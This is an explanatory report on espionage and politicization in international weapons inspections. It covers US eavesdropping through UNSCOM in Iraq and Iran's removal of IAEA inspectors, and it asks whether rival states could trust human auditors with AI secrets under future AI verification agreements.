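# Spying and politics in international inspections, and whether rival states could trust human auditors with AI secrets

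## What international inspectors do and which AI secrets they would see

International inspectors are officials who enter a state to check whether it is keeping an agreement with other states. They have counted missiles, sampled chemicals and sealed stores of uranium. Most work for an international organisation, called an inspectorate, and some are on loan from a government. The inspected state opens its sites to them, and verifying states, often its rivals, rely on their findings. Researchers have proposed similar inspections for artificial intelligence (AI), where the most valuable items on site are files that a thief could copy. Past inspections give rival states reasons for caution. In the 1990s US intelligence used UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the country's leaders, and Iran has repeatedly removed nuclear inspectors whom it distrusted or found inconvenient.

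### The inspector as a trusted intermediary

Suppose states A and B agree that neither will train an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computing. A lets an inspector into its data centre, a building full of the specialised chips on which AI runs. The inspector counts the chips, compares the records of their use with the agreed limit, and then tells B either "compliant" or "not compliant". Such an inspector is a trusted intermediary, a person or body that sees one side's secrets and tells the other side only whether the first is keeping the rules.

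B would struggle to get that answer alone. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study of how states could check AI agreements, Harack, Trager and colleagues note that satellite images show roughly how big a data centre is but not what its chips are computing. Spies might learn more, but a state that uses secret intelligence to accuse a rival risks exposing its source. B also has little reason to rely on A's word, especially since A is usually claiming that it doesn't have something or isn't doing something. A can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but to prove that it has no forbidden model, it may have to show the inspector a great deal of evidence of different kinds.

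The arrangement depends on two promises from the inspector. The first is to let B learn nothing beyond the verdict. The second is to be honest with both sides and base the verdict on the evidence, whichever side it helps.

Espionage breaks the promise of secrecy when an inspector, or somebody who exploits an inspector's access, passes on collateral information, meaning anything an inspection reveals beyond what the inspectorate needs to judge compliance. Politicization, which breaks the promise of honesty, is the use of the inspectorate, its findings or accusations against it for a purpose other than judging compliance. For example, B might press for a harsh verdict to justify sanctions, or A might call an honest inspector a spy to escape a bad finding. Either can happen without the other, since a spy may still report truthfully on compliance and an inspector who leaks nothing may still slant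 the verdict.

### The main inspectorates

The UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM carried out inspections there until 1998. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) replaced it in December 1999 under revised rules. UNMOVIC's inspectors worked in Iraq from November 2002 until March 2003, when they left just before the US-led invasion.

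The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, checks that states do not divert declared nuclear material to weapons. Its inspections let states sell civilian nuclear technology with some assurance about how the buyer will use it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, has carried out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. It has overseen the destruction of declared stockpiles and also visits civilian chemical plants.

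The Security Council imposed UNSCOM on Iraq just after it lost the Gulf War. The IAEA and the OPCW depend mainly on treaties that states chose to join. An inspectorate for AI in the United States and China would need the same kind of consent, so either state could refuse to sign if it feared spying.

### The transparency–security tradeoff

Access that proves compliance also reveals things that a rival can exploit. Harack and colleagues treat this transparency–security tradeoff as the central political difficulty for some AI agreements. They give the example of inspectors who visit a military base to check nuclear weapons and inevitably learn something about the base's capabilities and weak points. They also cite Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UNSCOM partly because he feared that its inspections would expose his security apparatus to foreign powers that wanted to attack his regime. A state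 with no hidden weapons can therefore still have a reason to keep inspectors out, and outsiders can't easily distinguish it from a state that is hiding them.

The tradeoff is more severe when a site is more sensitive and when an inspection can't be limited narrowly to compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, has no formal verification system, and one of the main reasons is that proper checks would mean gathering information on civilian biotechnology, possibly including trade secrets. The tradeoff also depends on what the rival already knows. If B's satellites and spies have found out everything an inspector might let slip, A loses nothing more by letting the inspector in. The tradeoff also disappears if a method of checking reveals only whether A is complying. Real inspections fall somewhere between these extremes, and political scientists have formally modelled when a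 state will accept them.

### The AI secrets at stake

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called model weights. Developers produce them through training, in which chips process enormous quantities of data and adjust the numbers step by step. Training therefore requires data, algorithms (the code and methods that govern training) and computing hardware. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) name models, data and code as the information that most needs protection from theft. They warn that unrestrained verification could itself compromise this information. An inspection might also involve information about where the hardware is, what armed forces do with it, and the tests that the verifying side brings.

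| Secret | What a rival gains from it | Who would want it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The finished model, without the cost of training it | Rival governments and developers; groups too poor to train such a model |
| Training methods | The means to build better models with its own chips | Competing developers and the governments that back them |
| Training data | Material for its own models, and any private or official information in the data | Competing developers; intelligence services |
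| Location and capacity of computing sites | Targets for physical or cyber attack, and an estimate of national strength | Military planners; intelligence services |
| Military uses | Knowledge of what a weapon or planning system can do and where it fails | Rival armed forces |
| The verifying side's tests | A way to pass while breaking the rules; dangerous technical knowledge | The inspected state; anyone seeking weapons |

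A thief would most want a model's weights, because training a model costs far more than copying one. Harack and colleagues put the cost of creating the largest models of their time at hundreds of millions of dollars, while somebody who already has a large model can modify it and run it on a small scale for thousands. The largest digital objects that inspectors might examine are completed models and collections of training data. These range from gigabytes to petabytes (millions of gigabytes), so nobody could memorize them, and a thief would need a device or a network connection to take them. But an expert may be able to grasp the useful part of a training method in an afternoon and describe it to a colleague a year later.

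States and companies fear somewhat different losses. According to *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026), states worry that rivals will exploit vulnerabilities in their industrial or military systems, while companies worry that competitors will learn the insights behind their commercial advantage. Inspecting a private laboratory in a treaty state would raise both worries, and the company might object to an inspector whom its government was ready to accept.

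The location of computing sites matters most to armed forces. The easiest way for an inspector to check an agreement about chips would be to find every chip at its declared address, but Harack and colleagues expect a military that regards its chips as a crucial part of its power to refuse to reveal all of their addresses. Counting the chips can also embarrass a state by showing that it has fewer than it led others to believe.

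The least obvious secret on the list is the verifying side's tests. If B wants to know whether A's model could help somebody make a biological weapon, its test may have to contain some of the knowledge needed to make one, which B does not want to hand over. Harack adds that if A knows the questions in advance, it can prepare a model that passes them and still defeats the purpose of the rule. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to keep A's model secret from B and B's questions secret from A.

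### Hardware inspectors and human assessors

An inspector, in the narrow sense, confirms that buildings and hardware match what the inspected state has declared. A human assessor examines the content of code, data or models to judge whether the state is complying. The everyday word "auditor" covers both.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who would visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. Scher and Thiergart wrote the study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that campaigns for an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. MIRI's *Summary* of the study adds that inspectors would examine chips for tampering and audit the site's security.

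Harack and colleagues think that inspecting data centres offers a very promising tradeoff between transparency and security. Inspectors using only their unaided senses would see the layout, the hardware and the connections between machines, which is what they came to check, but they could not see the running model. The argument is persuasive for weights and training methods but weaker for location and capacity, since inspectors learn where a site is by travelling to it and how large it is by counting the machines. The argument also depends on inspectors bringing nothing that records or transmits, but under the proposals they would install cameras.

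The number of AI chips limits how thoroughly inspectors can check hardware. There were already millions when Harack and colleagues wrote, and inspecting even one specialised data centre in detail might be a substantial task. They therefore propose that inspectors check each site thoroughly at the start, return to examine small portions of the hardware after maintenance or when the verifying side raises a challenge, and make random visits.

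Assessors get much closer to the secrets. They might read a plan for a training run, look through part of a data set, or study the results of tests on a model. Software can do some of this work. Harack argues that all sides can inspect every byte of a program and confirm that it will retain and transmit only what the task requires, but that no such guarantee exists for a person. Harack and colleagues likewise argue that an operator can verifiably wipe a computer's memory but not an assessor's.

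They still see uses for human assessors, for instance while automated tests are immature or when someone has to interpret a test result that looks wrong. In one of their schemes, the assessor works inside a neutral data centre that both sides check and guard, and may send out one bit per judgment, enough for a yes or a no. This applies the case of states A and B to secret models, except that the intermediary goes home knowing far more than the number of chips.

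### Proposals for AI inspections, and their status in late 2026

Several research groups have drafted agreements or verification methods that would use inspectors, assessors or auditors, usually with the United States and China in mind. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), also of MIRI, propose a coalition led by the two countries that would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. Verification is a key part of the proposal because the parties do not trust each other. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checks. Three depend on technical devices in or around the chips, and three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviewed staff, and national intelligence agencies.

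The most recent proposals date from November 2026. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue for limits on the development and release of advanced AI, and for opening those limits to outside verification and independent audit. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) sort verification methods into those based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They caution that some methods are more mature than others and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing.

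Governments have not gone nearly as far. Official talks on AI between the United States and China came out of a summit in Beijing in May 2026, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes any such discussion as vulnerable to concerns over access and verification, among other things. In September, after a second summit in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments confirmed the channel. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted at the time that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

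In November the two presidents met again, in Shenzhen, and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government had explained by the end of the month how the agreement would work. Checking it would be hard in any case. Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules for AI-enabled weapons only to a very limited extent today, and expect verification to remain limited even after five years of serious effort.

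None of these announcements mentions inspectors. As of early December 2026, no known agreement between the United States and China, or between any other rivals, admits international inspectors to AI data centres or lets human assessors examine AI models. Part of the reason is technical. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify rules about the computing done in data centres, but could probably do so after those same five years of work. Scher and Thiergart also expect most of the methods they survey to need years of research. Their main exception is physical inspection, which governments could begin immediately if they were willing to let inspectors in.

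## How US intelligence used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq

UNSCOM's inspectors had the right to enter any site in Iraq, and US intelligence services used the inspections to listen to the country's security forces and army in two separate operations. One grew out of radio scanners that inspectors began carrying in 1996 with the approval of UNSCOM's chairman, and the United States took it over in March 1998. In the other, US technicians hid antennas in equipment they installed for UNSCOM, whose leaders later said they had not known about it. US officials confirmed the scanner operation in January 1999 but declined to comment directly on the antennas, which reporters described from documents and the accounts of unnamed officials.

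### Why UNSCOM needed governments' intelligence

The Security Council had expected Iraq to declare its banned weapons and UNSCOM to check the declaration. By the summer of 1991 Iraq was clearly holding weapons back, so UNSCOM had to search for them. It had no aircraft, informants or listening posts of its own. Scott Ritter, a former intelligence officer in the US Marine Corps, joined that September to organise the information that governments sent in.

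In *Scott Ritter* (Sutterlin, 1998), an oral history interview for Yale University, Ritter described how much of UNSCOM's intelligence support came from the United States. The US Air Force flew a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft over sites that UNSCOM chose, and the US government paid for the flights. The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia set up an office called Gateway in Bahrain, where inspection teams assembled before flying to Baghdad. Gateway's staff briefed the teams before they left and helped to debrief them afterwards. The inspectors' observations then went to the governments, whose analysts sent their conclusions back to UNSCOM.

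Through Gateway, those governments regularly learned what inspectors saw, with UNSCOM's agreement. Other information leaked without UNSCOM's agreement. Inspectors on loan from governments promised in writing not to report home unless the chairman allowed it, but according to Ritter, all of them briefed their governments privately anyway. He said that Russian inspectors reported to Russian officials even while their team was in Iraq, and that those officials then briefed Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz.

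Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who led UNSCOM from 1997 to 1999, also knew of staff who leaked to their governments. In *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM* (Scoblic, 1999), an interview given just after he stepped down, he added that he did not mean the Americans. Ritter's position was ambiguous because the US Department of Defense paid him from July 1995 while he ran some of UNSCOM's most sensitive work.

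Israeli help changed UNSCOM's search. For years UNSCOM had avoided close contact with Israeli intelligence because it was too politically sensitive. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM from 1991 to 1997, told Ritter, "If this gets out, we're dead," but he approved the cooperation in 1994. Israeli analysts helped the inspectors work out which Iraqi organisations were moving weapons around. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected to Jordan, and Iraq had to admit that it had been hiding material. According to TIME's *Bugging Saddam* (1999), Kamel told the CIA that the Special Republican Guard and the Special Security Organization ran the concealment.

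The two organisations that hid the weapons also guarded Saddam. They used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs, so anybody listening for orders to move missile parts could also learn how they protected him. Ekeus later said he had explained this overlap to members of the Security Council in early 1997. Even careful inspectors could hardly investigate how Iraq hid its weapons without gathering information that would interest a government hoping to overthrow Saddam.

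### The scanners that inspectors carried in 1996 and 1997

*U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999), a Washington Post article, recounts the history of the eavesdropping based on interviews with US and UN officials. Ritter came up with the idea, and on a trip to Israel he asked the country's intelligence service for commercial radio scanners and portable recorders. Ekeus approved the plan in 1996. The inspectors were soon intercepting communications of the Special Security Organization, the Special Republican Guard, the office of Saddam's secretary and the Iraqi directorate that dealt with UNSCOM.

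Iraq encrypted this traffic and UNSCOM could not decode it, so inspectors hand-delivered the recordings to analysis centres in Britain, Israel and the United States. Some contained warnings that inspectors were on their way to a site, or orders to hide things there. The translations came back too late for UNSCOM to catch anyone in the act, but it learned from them how the concealment worked.

*US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999), a Boston Globe article, gives a somewhat different account of the equipment. Lynch's sources said that the United States had supplied it, and that inspectors could listen to Iraqi radios and mobile phones from their headquarters in Baghdad. In both accounts, UN inspectors ran and controlled the programme. Ekeus told Lynch this, and Ritter said the same, adding that if his team came across information about Saddam's personal safety, "we would dump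 it".

UNSCOM could discard its own copy of the recordings, but analysts working for three governments had them too. In an interview with Sutterlin in October 1998, before any of this became public, Ritter acknowledged that his investigations had yielded a great deal about the Special Republican Guard that had nothing to do with arms control. He said the chairman had allowed him to work on this material with experts in Israel, the United States and Britain, and that it was "extremely naive" to deny that their governments found it valuable.

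US officials did not deny it either. They told Lippman and Gellman that the intercepts were meant to help UNSCOM and that anything else the United States learned was a bonus. In their view, this stayed within UNSCOM's mandate. They were describing the whole operation, including its later phase, and no public record separates what the United States gained before March 1998 from what it gained afterwards.

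### The US takeover in March 1998

Accounts differ on why the United States took over. US officials said that Ekeus and Butler had feared for inspectors' lives if the Iraqis found the scanners on them. TIME adds that the British analysts were tired of working through thousands of hours of conversation, 99 percent of it useless. Ritter said that Washington pressed Britain and Israel to withdraw because it wanted to control the intelligence. He also said, in the Village Voice article *A Most Unusual Collection Agency* (Vest and Madsen, 1999), that the British had pulled out when the Americans would not explain how they would use the data. These explanations are compatible, since Butler may have worried about his inspectors while US agencies saw a chance to keep the intelligence to themselves.

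Nobody had to carry the new system. Its automated receivers tracked frequencies of interest to the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. They relayed the signals through a satellite link in a nearby country to NSA headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the agency decoded and translated them. TIME reports that officers of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, entered Baghdad as members of an UNSCOM team and planted the devices, which the CIA and NSA had disguised as everyday objects.

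Other newspapers gave different accounts of the installation. Vest and Madsen point out that the New York Times wrote of a single CIA spy and the Wall Street Journal of a single NSA device. The route of the intercepts to Fort Meade is much better established, because US officials described it.

Washington also limited access to the results within UNSCOM to Butler and his deputy, Charles Duelfer. Duelfer was an American who had been a deputy assistant secretary of state (Sutterlin, 2000, *Interview with Charles A. Duelfer*). Israel had provided complete transcripts of the earlier recordings, but the NSA sent back partial ones. Some UNSCOM officials suspected the agency of delaying the transcripts to avoid revealing how well the system worked.

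US officials insisted that they had passed on everything relevant to UNSCOM's task, but UNSCOM could not check this. Its officials became so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to visit Fort Meade and look at the raw material. Such a visit could not prove that the material shown was complete.

Ritter told Lynch that UNSCOM had received no briefings on the intercepts by the time he resigned in August. US officials replied that they had cut off only Ritter, citing his marriage to a Russian and a Justice Department investigation into whether he had improperly passed classified information to Israel. Since Ritter was no longer entitled to see the intelligence, he was poorly placed to know what Butler and Duelfer received.

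Ritter knew one of the people who operated the system. According to him, the Americans required the operator to be a foreigner with a US security clearance, and UNSCOM brought in an Australian specialist in July 1998. A few weeks later, the Australian told Ritter that there was a very large amount of data, that nobody had told him whether any of it was useful, and that the operation did not match what UNSCOM was supposed to be doing. This is second-hand evidence from a man in a dispute with the US government, but it fits what the officials said about the NSA's control of the data.

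When the story broke, Butler told reporters it was "completely false" that he had handed an intelligence function to the Americans. He said in July 1999 that he had approved some technical help from intelligence agencies and refused other proposals because they could have compromised UNSCOM's integrity. He also said UNSCOM relied less on governments' intelligence in 1998 than in the two years before. Butler may well have approved fewer operations than Ekeus, but his denial is hard to reconcile with US officials' account of the 1998 system, in which the NSA collected all the raw intercepts and UNSCOM received a selection.

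Reports also conflict on what happened to the devices when the inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. TIME's sources said the departing UN staff carried them out in their baggage. Lippman and Gellman found indications that the monitoring continued, and Lynch's sources believed it did.

### Ritter's resignation and the disclosures of January 1999

Ritter resigned on 26 August 1998, three weeks after Iraq had banned further weapons inspections. The Arms Control Association, a US research and advocacy group, reports that he denounced the Security Council in his letter to Butler for refusing to enforce its resolutions. He complained that the United States had stopped supporting confrontational inspections. He told Sutterlin that Secretary of State Madeleine Albright would phone Butler to have an inspection called off, and that Butler would comply. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament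 group, notes that shortly before Ritter resigned, the Washington Post had reported US intervention in inspections.

Within days, Iraq's ambassador wrote to the Security Council that the resignation confirmed US control of UNSCOM, according to the catalogue summary of the United Nations' *Letter dated 30 August 1998 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1998).

The eavesdropping became public on 6 January 1999, when the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to penetrate Saddam's security forces. The Post wrote that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had evidence of this. In a statement the same day, the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999), Annan's spokesman said that Annan had only rumours and "no evidence of any kind". He added that UNSCOM answered to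 the Security Council and that Annan was not responsible for overseeing its operations. Butler told reporters that UNSCOM had never spied for anybody.

The US government's first answers were narrower than they sounded. In *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, Lippman and Goshko (1999) quote a State Department spokesman who denied that the United States had worked with UNSCOM to collect information for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime. They note that this left open the possibility that an operation meant to find weapons had also produced information that Washington used for its own ends. Officials soon described such an operation, and on 8 January the Post published their confirmation of the radio intercepts, along with details it had withheld since the previous autumn at the request of US officials.

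The leaks had political motives. Sources told Lippman and Goshko that Annan and his advisers wanted to get rid of Butler, whom Iraq, Russia and China also opposed. TIME reported that the Clinton administration was convinced senior members of Annan's staff were responsible for the leaks. If so, the leaks were a case of politicization. The main point of the accusation was still true, as the US confirmed two days later.

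Ekeus came closer to Iraq's view over time. In January 1999 he defended the eavesdropping as a UN operation that helped find hidden weapons. By July 2002 he was accusing the United States and other countries of manipulating the inspections. BBC News' *Iraq arms teams were 'manipulated'* (2002) reports his claim that the United States had sought information on how Iraq's security services were organised and on Saddam's whereabouts. The Irish Times' *America ‘exploited’ UN Iraq arms inspectors* adds his claim that crises were sometimes created that could have served as a basis for military action. Ekeus had harshly criticised Iraq in the past and had approved the scanners, so he had little reason to invent a story that embarrassed UNSCOM.

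Ritter's later claims need more caution. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* describes press reports of a forthcoming book in which he wrote that the CIA had placed covert operatives on inspection teams. He suggested that a team with nine CIA officials, which was in Iraq at the time, might have orchestrated a coup attempt in June 1996. The New York Times, which had seen proofs of the book, noted that he did not provide evidence for all his claims. Butler accused him of describing meetings that he had not attended or that never took place.

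Ritter also changed his mind about Iraq. In October 1998 he told Sutterlin that the country still had a large portion of the weapons it wanted to keep. In a June 2000 article, excerpted in SourceWatch's *Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament*, he wrote that by 1997 Iraq had no meaningful quantities of chemical or biological agents. Still, his account of the scanners and the US takeover is credible in outline because US officials confirmed most of it, though they did not confirm his suggestion about the coup.

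### The antennas in UNSCOM's equipment

On 2 March 1999 the Washington Post reported a different operation. UNSCOM watched Iraqi factories and other sites with some 150 cameras, according to the Arms Control Association's *Leaving Behind the UNSCOM Legacy in Iraq*. In 1996 US technicians installed equipment to transmit the pictures to UNSCOM's headquarters in Baghdad. The Post's sources said the technicians had hidden antennas in this equipment that intercepted microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their units, according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*.

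CBS News also reports that the technicians who installed and maintained the system were intelligence operatives, and that at least two others whom the US government had lent to UNSCOM to run it worked for the CIA. Their jobs gave them a reason to visit the equipment and open it. Iraqis who knew UNSCOM was transmitting video from a site would have had little reason to question another antenna there.

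The scanner operation had begun as a way of finding weapons, whereas the antennas picked up orders to infantry and armoured forces in the field, which had nothing to do with UNSCOM's mandate. According to the Post, UNSCOM did not authorise the interception and gained nothing from it.

The evidence is good but incomplete. The Post relied on documents and unnamed US government employees, and the White House did not deny the report. Its spokesman, David Leavy, acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but would not comment on whether it had done so without UNSCOM's knowledge. He said everything the United States did was meant to help UNSCOM overcome Iraq's efforts to hide its weapons. If the Post was right about which communications the antennas picked up, that explanation is weak, since an inspector would learn little about hidden missiles from the movements of an ordinary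 tank unit.

Annan, Butler and Ekeus all denied knowing of such an operation. Butler was less dismissive when he later spoke to Scoblic than he had been in January. He said that someone might have added "an extra circuit" to equipment given to UNSCOM and that people had argued this credibly, but that he did not know whether it was true. He was unlikely to have found out, because UNSCOM relied on the suspected technicians to look after the equipment.

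### Whether the inspections supplied targets for the December 1998 strikes

From 16 to 19 December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in Operation Desert Fox. Many of the buildings they hit belonged to organisations that UNSCOM had been investigating, including the headquarters of the Special Security Organization and of the Special Republican Guard. Lynch reported that they also destroyed the home of Saddam's secretary, who directed the concealment of weapons. He said it was unclear whether the United States had used the intercepts to help choose its targets.

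The most detailed evidence comes from the defence analyst William Arkin, who obtained the target list and communicated with almost a dozen officers and analysts familiar with the planning. Arkin (1999) counts 100 targets in *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose*. Of these, 49 were palaces or belonged to the secret police, guard and transport organisations around the regime. Another 35 were part of Iraq's air defences, three were Republican Guard bases in the south, and only 13 were connected to chemical or biological weapons or ballistic missiles. The list named the barracks of individual battalions. Arkin writes that the folders UNSCOM had compiled for inspecting particular buildings and offices became the basis of the folders that pilots and missile crews used to attack them.

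The US was accused of bombing the regime rather than the weapons, but the White House (1999) said the targets included the facilities of organisations that concealed banned weapons. Those organisations also protected Saddam, so the target list is consistent with either purpose. Leavy denied that intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM had been used to change the regime, but this does not rule out its use in choosing bombing targets.

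The evidence that the intercepts themselves helped Washington against Iraq is weaker. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, relayed a report in which US and UN officials said that missiles had hit some targets selected using data from the espionage mission. Officials admitted to TIME that the NSA's devices had recorded details of possible bombing targets, though one senior intelligence official said that they helped "only moderately". Other officials told Lippman and Gellman that the intelligence Washington kept had been of little value in its campaign against the Iraqi government, though they had an obvious interest in saying so. But the United States was also watching Iraq by satellite and other means, so the intercepts may have added little.

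The inspection folders probably mattered more, and compiling them required no hidden microphones. To search a building properly, inspectors had to record who worked there and how its rooms were laid out, and US planners used the same facts to choose what to bomb. UNSCOM had also catalogued hard-to-replace machinery at Iraq's missile plants, and according to Arkin, destroying it would have slowed any return to banned missiles.

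### What UNSCOM achieved

UNSCOM nonetheless did much of what the Security Council had created it to do. After the strikes, the Council asked the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim to lead a panel on the state of Iraq's disarmament. The panel's report, in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999), credits UNSCOM with destroying or otherwise accounting for 817 of the 819 longer-range missiles that Iraq had imported. UNSCOM had supervised or certified the elimination of more than 88,000 chemical munitions, filled and unfilled, and over 600 tonnes of chemical agents. It had also uncovered a biological weapons programme whose full extent Iraq had concealed until 1995, and overseen the destruction of its main factory.

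The panel concluded that most of Iraq's banned weapons programmes were gone but that some questions remained open. Iraq had not given convincing evidence about 550 shells filled with mustard agent, which it said it had lost, or about its work on the nerve agent VX. The panel also found critical gaps in what UNSCOM knew about the biological programme. Springer notes that 14 of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, so they were partly judging their own organisations' work. But several of the findings reflected badly on the inspectors by showing gaps in their knowledge.

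It is hard to say how much the eavesdropping helped. The biological programme was discovered before UNSCOM began using the scanners, and the panel saw signs of diminishing returns in the later years, when they were in use. Ritter admitted that his inspections of the concealment system had not found a weapon, and he blamed this on Iraqi guards who blocked or delayed the inspectors while others emptied the site. He believed the inspections had proved that Iraq was lying and had shown which organisations were hiding material. That knowledge was useful to UNSCOM, but it also made the inspections valuable to Iraq's enemies.

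### The gap in inspections from 1998 to 2002

The inspectors had already left Iraq before the disclosures, so the disclosures did not drive them out. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, Iraq banned inspections on 5 August 1998 and the remaining monitoring on 31 October. In December, Butler reported that his teams could not do their work, and critics later called his report biased. The inspectors left on 16 December, just before the bombing began, and inspections did not resume for almost four years. Denny (2002), in *Ex-Inspector Calls U.N. Iraq Resolution a Wonderful Document*, reports that the Security Council voted unanimously on 8 November 2002 to order new inspections, and UNMOVIC's teams began work in Iraq later that month.

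Sanctions were a major reason for the delay. Iraq said after the strikes that it would discuss the return of monitors only once the UN had lifted sanctions, and the permanent members of the Security Council disagreed about what Iraq still had to do. The spying made a settlement harder. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* reported on 8 January that Iraq claimed vindication. Russia wanted to abolish UNSCOM, and Butler announced in February that he would not seek another term. Amorim's panel recommended, among other reforms, that UNSCOM rely less on experts lent by governments.

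If US officials were right that the extra intelligence had been of little use, the United States lost more than it gained, because it had helped to discredit the only organisation that could send inspectors into Iraqi weapons plants. A retired CIA officer told Vest and Madsen that he hoped the intelligence had been worth the loss of access.

### Three forms of espionage through inspection

The two operations turned inspections into espionage in three ways, because the scanner operation did so differently after the United States took control of it.

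| | Scanners, 1996–97 | Automated system, 1998 | Hidden antennas, reported in 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approved it | Ekeus | The US government; Butler too, according to Ritter, though Butler denied handing over control | US intelligence; UNSCOM's leaders said they did not know |
| Who installed or carried it | UNSCOM inspectors | US intelligence officers on an UNSCOM team, according to TIME | US technicians working on UNSCOM's video system |
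| Who held the raw product | Analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States | The NSA | US intelligence |
| Who benefited | UNSCOM and the governments that analysed the recordings | The United States, with extracts for UNSCOM | The United States |

UNSCOM approved the use of the scanners, but governments could divert the intercepts. Ekeus had a defensible reason for listening to the units that hid weapons, and if UNSCOM had searched its inspectors' bags, it would have found only equipment that he had authorised. The weakness was in the decoding, because an inspectorate that has to send its raw material to a government for analysis cannot control what that government keeps.

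With the 1998 system, the United States took over intelligence collection that UNSCOM had started. UNSCOM depended on the United States for technology that it could not replace, which left Butler in a weak position to set conditions. Resistance was still possible, however. Ritter recalled that Ekeus had more than once threatened to shut down the U-2 flights unless the Americans ran them as he wished. A chairman can make that threat only if he is willing to lose the intelligence, and by 1998 UNSCOM was trying to penetrate Iraq's concealment system and could not do it alone.

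If the Post's account is correct, the antennas collected intelligence without the inspectorate's knowledge. UNSCOM's leaders could then have sworn truthfully that they were not spying, so their honesty did not protect Iraq. An AI inspectorate would face the same danger if it installed security cameras in data centres, as Scher and Thiergart propose, and let one government supply and maintain them. Both the inspectors and the inspected state would need the skill and authority to take the cameras apart.

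## How Iran has refused and removed nuclear inspectors

States that accept inspection by treaty can usually refuse a named inspector, or withdraw their consent later, without giving a reason. The Security Council gave Iraq no such right over UNSCOM's inspectors. The right protects a state from people it suspects of spying, but it also lets the state get rid of inspectors who are too good at their job. Iran has used it several times since 2007, and in 2023 removed about a third of the core group of experienced inspectors the IAEA had assigned there. Since June 2025 Iran has gone further and kept every inspector away from the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed.

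### How a state accepts or refuses an inspector

An inspector may work in a state only after designation, the procedure by which the state accepts that person by name. The IAEA's rules come from INFCIRC/153, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has put online. It is the model for the agency's agreements with states that have joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) and given up the right to nuclear weapons.

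Under paragraph 85, the IAEA's Director General sends the state the name, qualifications, nationality and grade of each official he wants to designate as an inspector. The state has 30 days to answer. He may designate only officials the state has accepted, so a state can block an inspector by not replying. Under paragraph 9, the state may also object to an inspector at any later time, and the IAEA must then propose someone else.

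Paragraph 9 contains the only check on this right. If a state's repeated refusal of inspectors would impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the 35-nation Board of Governors "with a view to appropriate action". The paragraph does not specify how many refusals count as repeated or what action would be appropriate.

The timing of notice also favours the state. Before most inspections, the IAEA must give the state the inspectors' names, a week ahead for most sites and 24 hours ahead for those with the most sensitive material. The notice rules do not stop a state from objecting to a named inspector at that point. The agency may, however, carry out some routine inspections unannounced.

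The Additional Protocol, an optional supplement that gives the IAEA wider access, changes the rules so that a state's silence counts as acceptance of an inspector. Article 11 gives the state three months to reject an official whom the Board has approved as an inspector, after which the designation takes effect. States also agree to issue inspectors with multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year, according to *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021), a summary by the US non-profit NTI. Without such a rule, a state can formally accept an inspector and then delay the visa.

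The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets stricter limits on rejecting inspectors. A state may object to an inspector it has already accepted, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once the OPCW has notified a state of an inspection, the state may not try to remove anyone named on the team. States must also accept enough inspectors for the OPCW to rotate them.

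| | IAEA model agreement | Additional Protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes inspectors | Director General | Director General, after the Board's approval | OPCW's Technical Secretariat |
| Time to object | 30 days | Three months | 30 days |
| Effect of silence | No designation | Designation | Designation |
| Reasons for objecting | Not required | Not required | Optional |
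| Objection to an inspector already accepted | At any time | At any time | At any time, with effect after 30 days |
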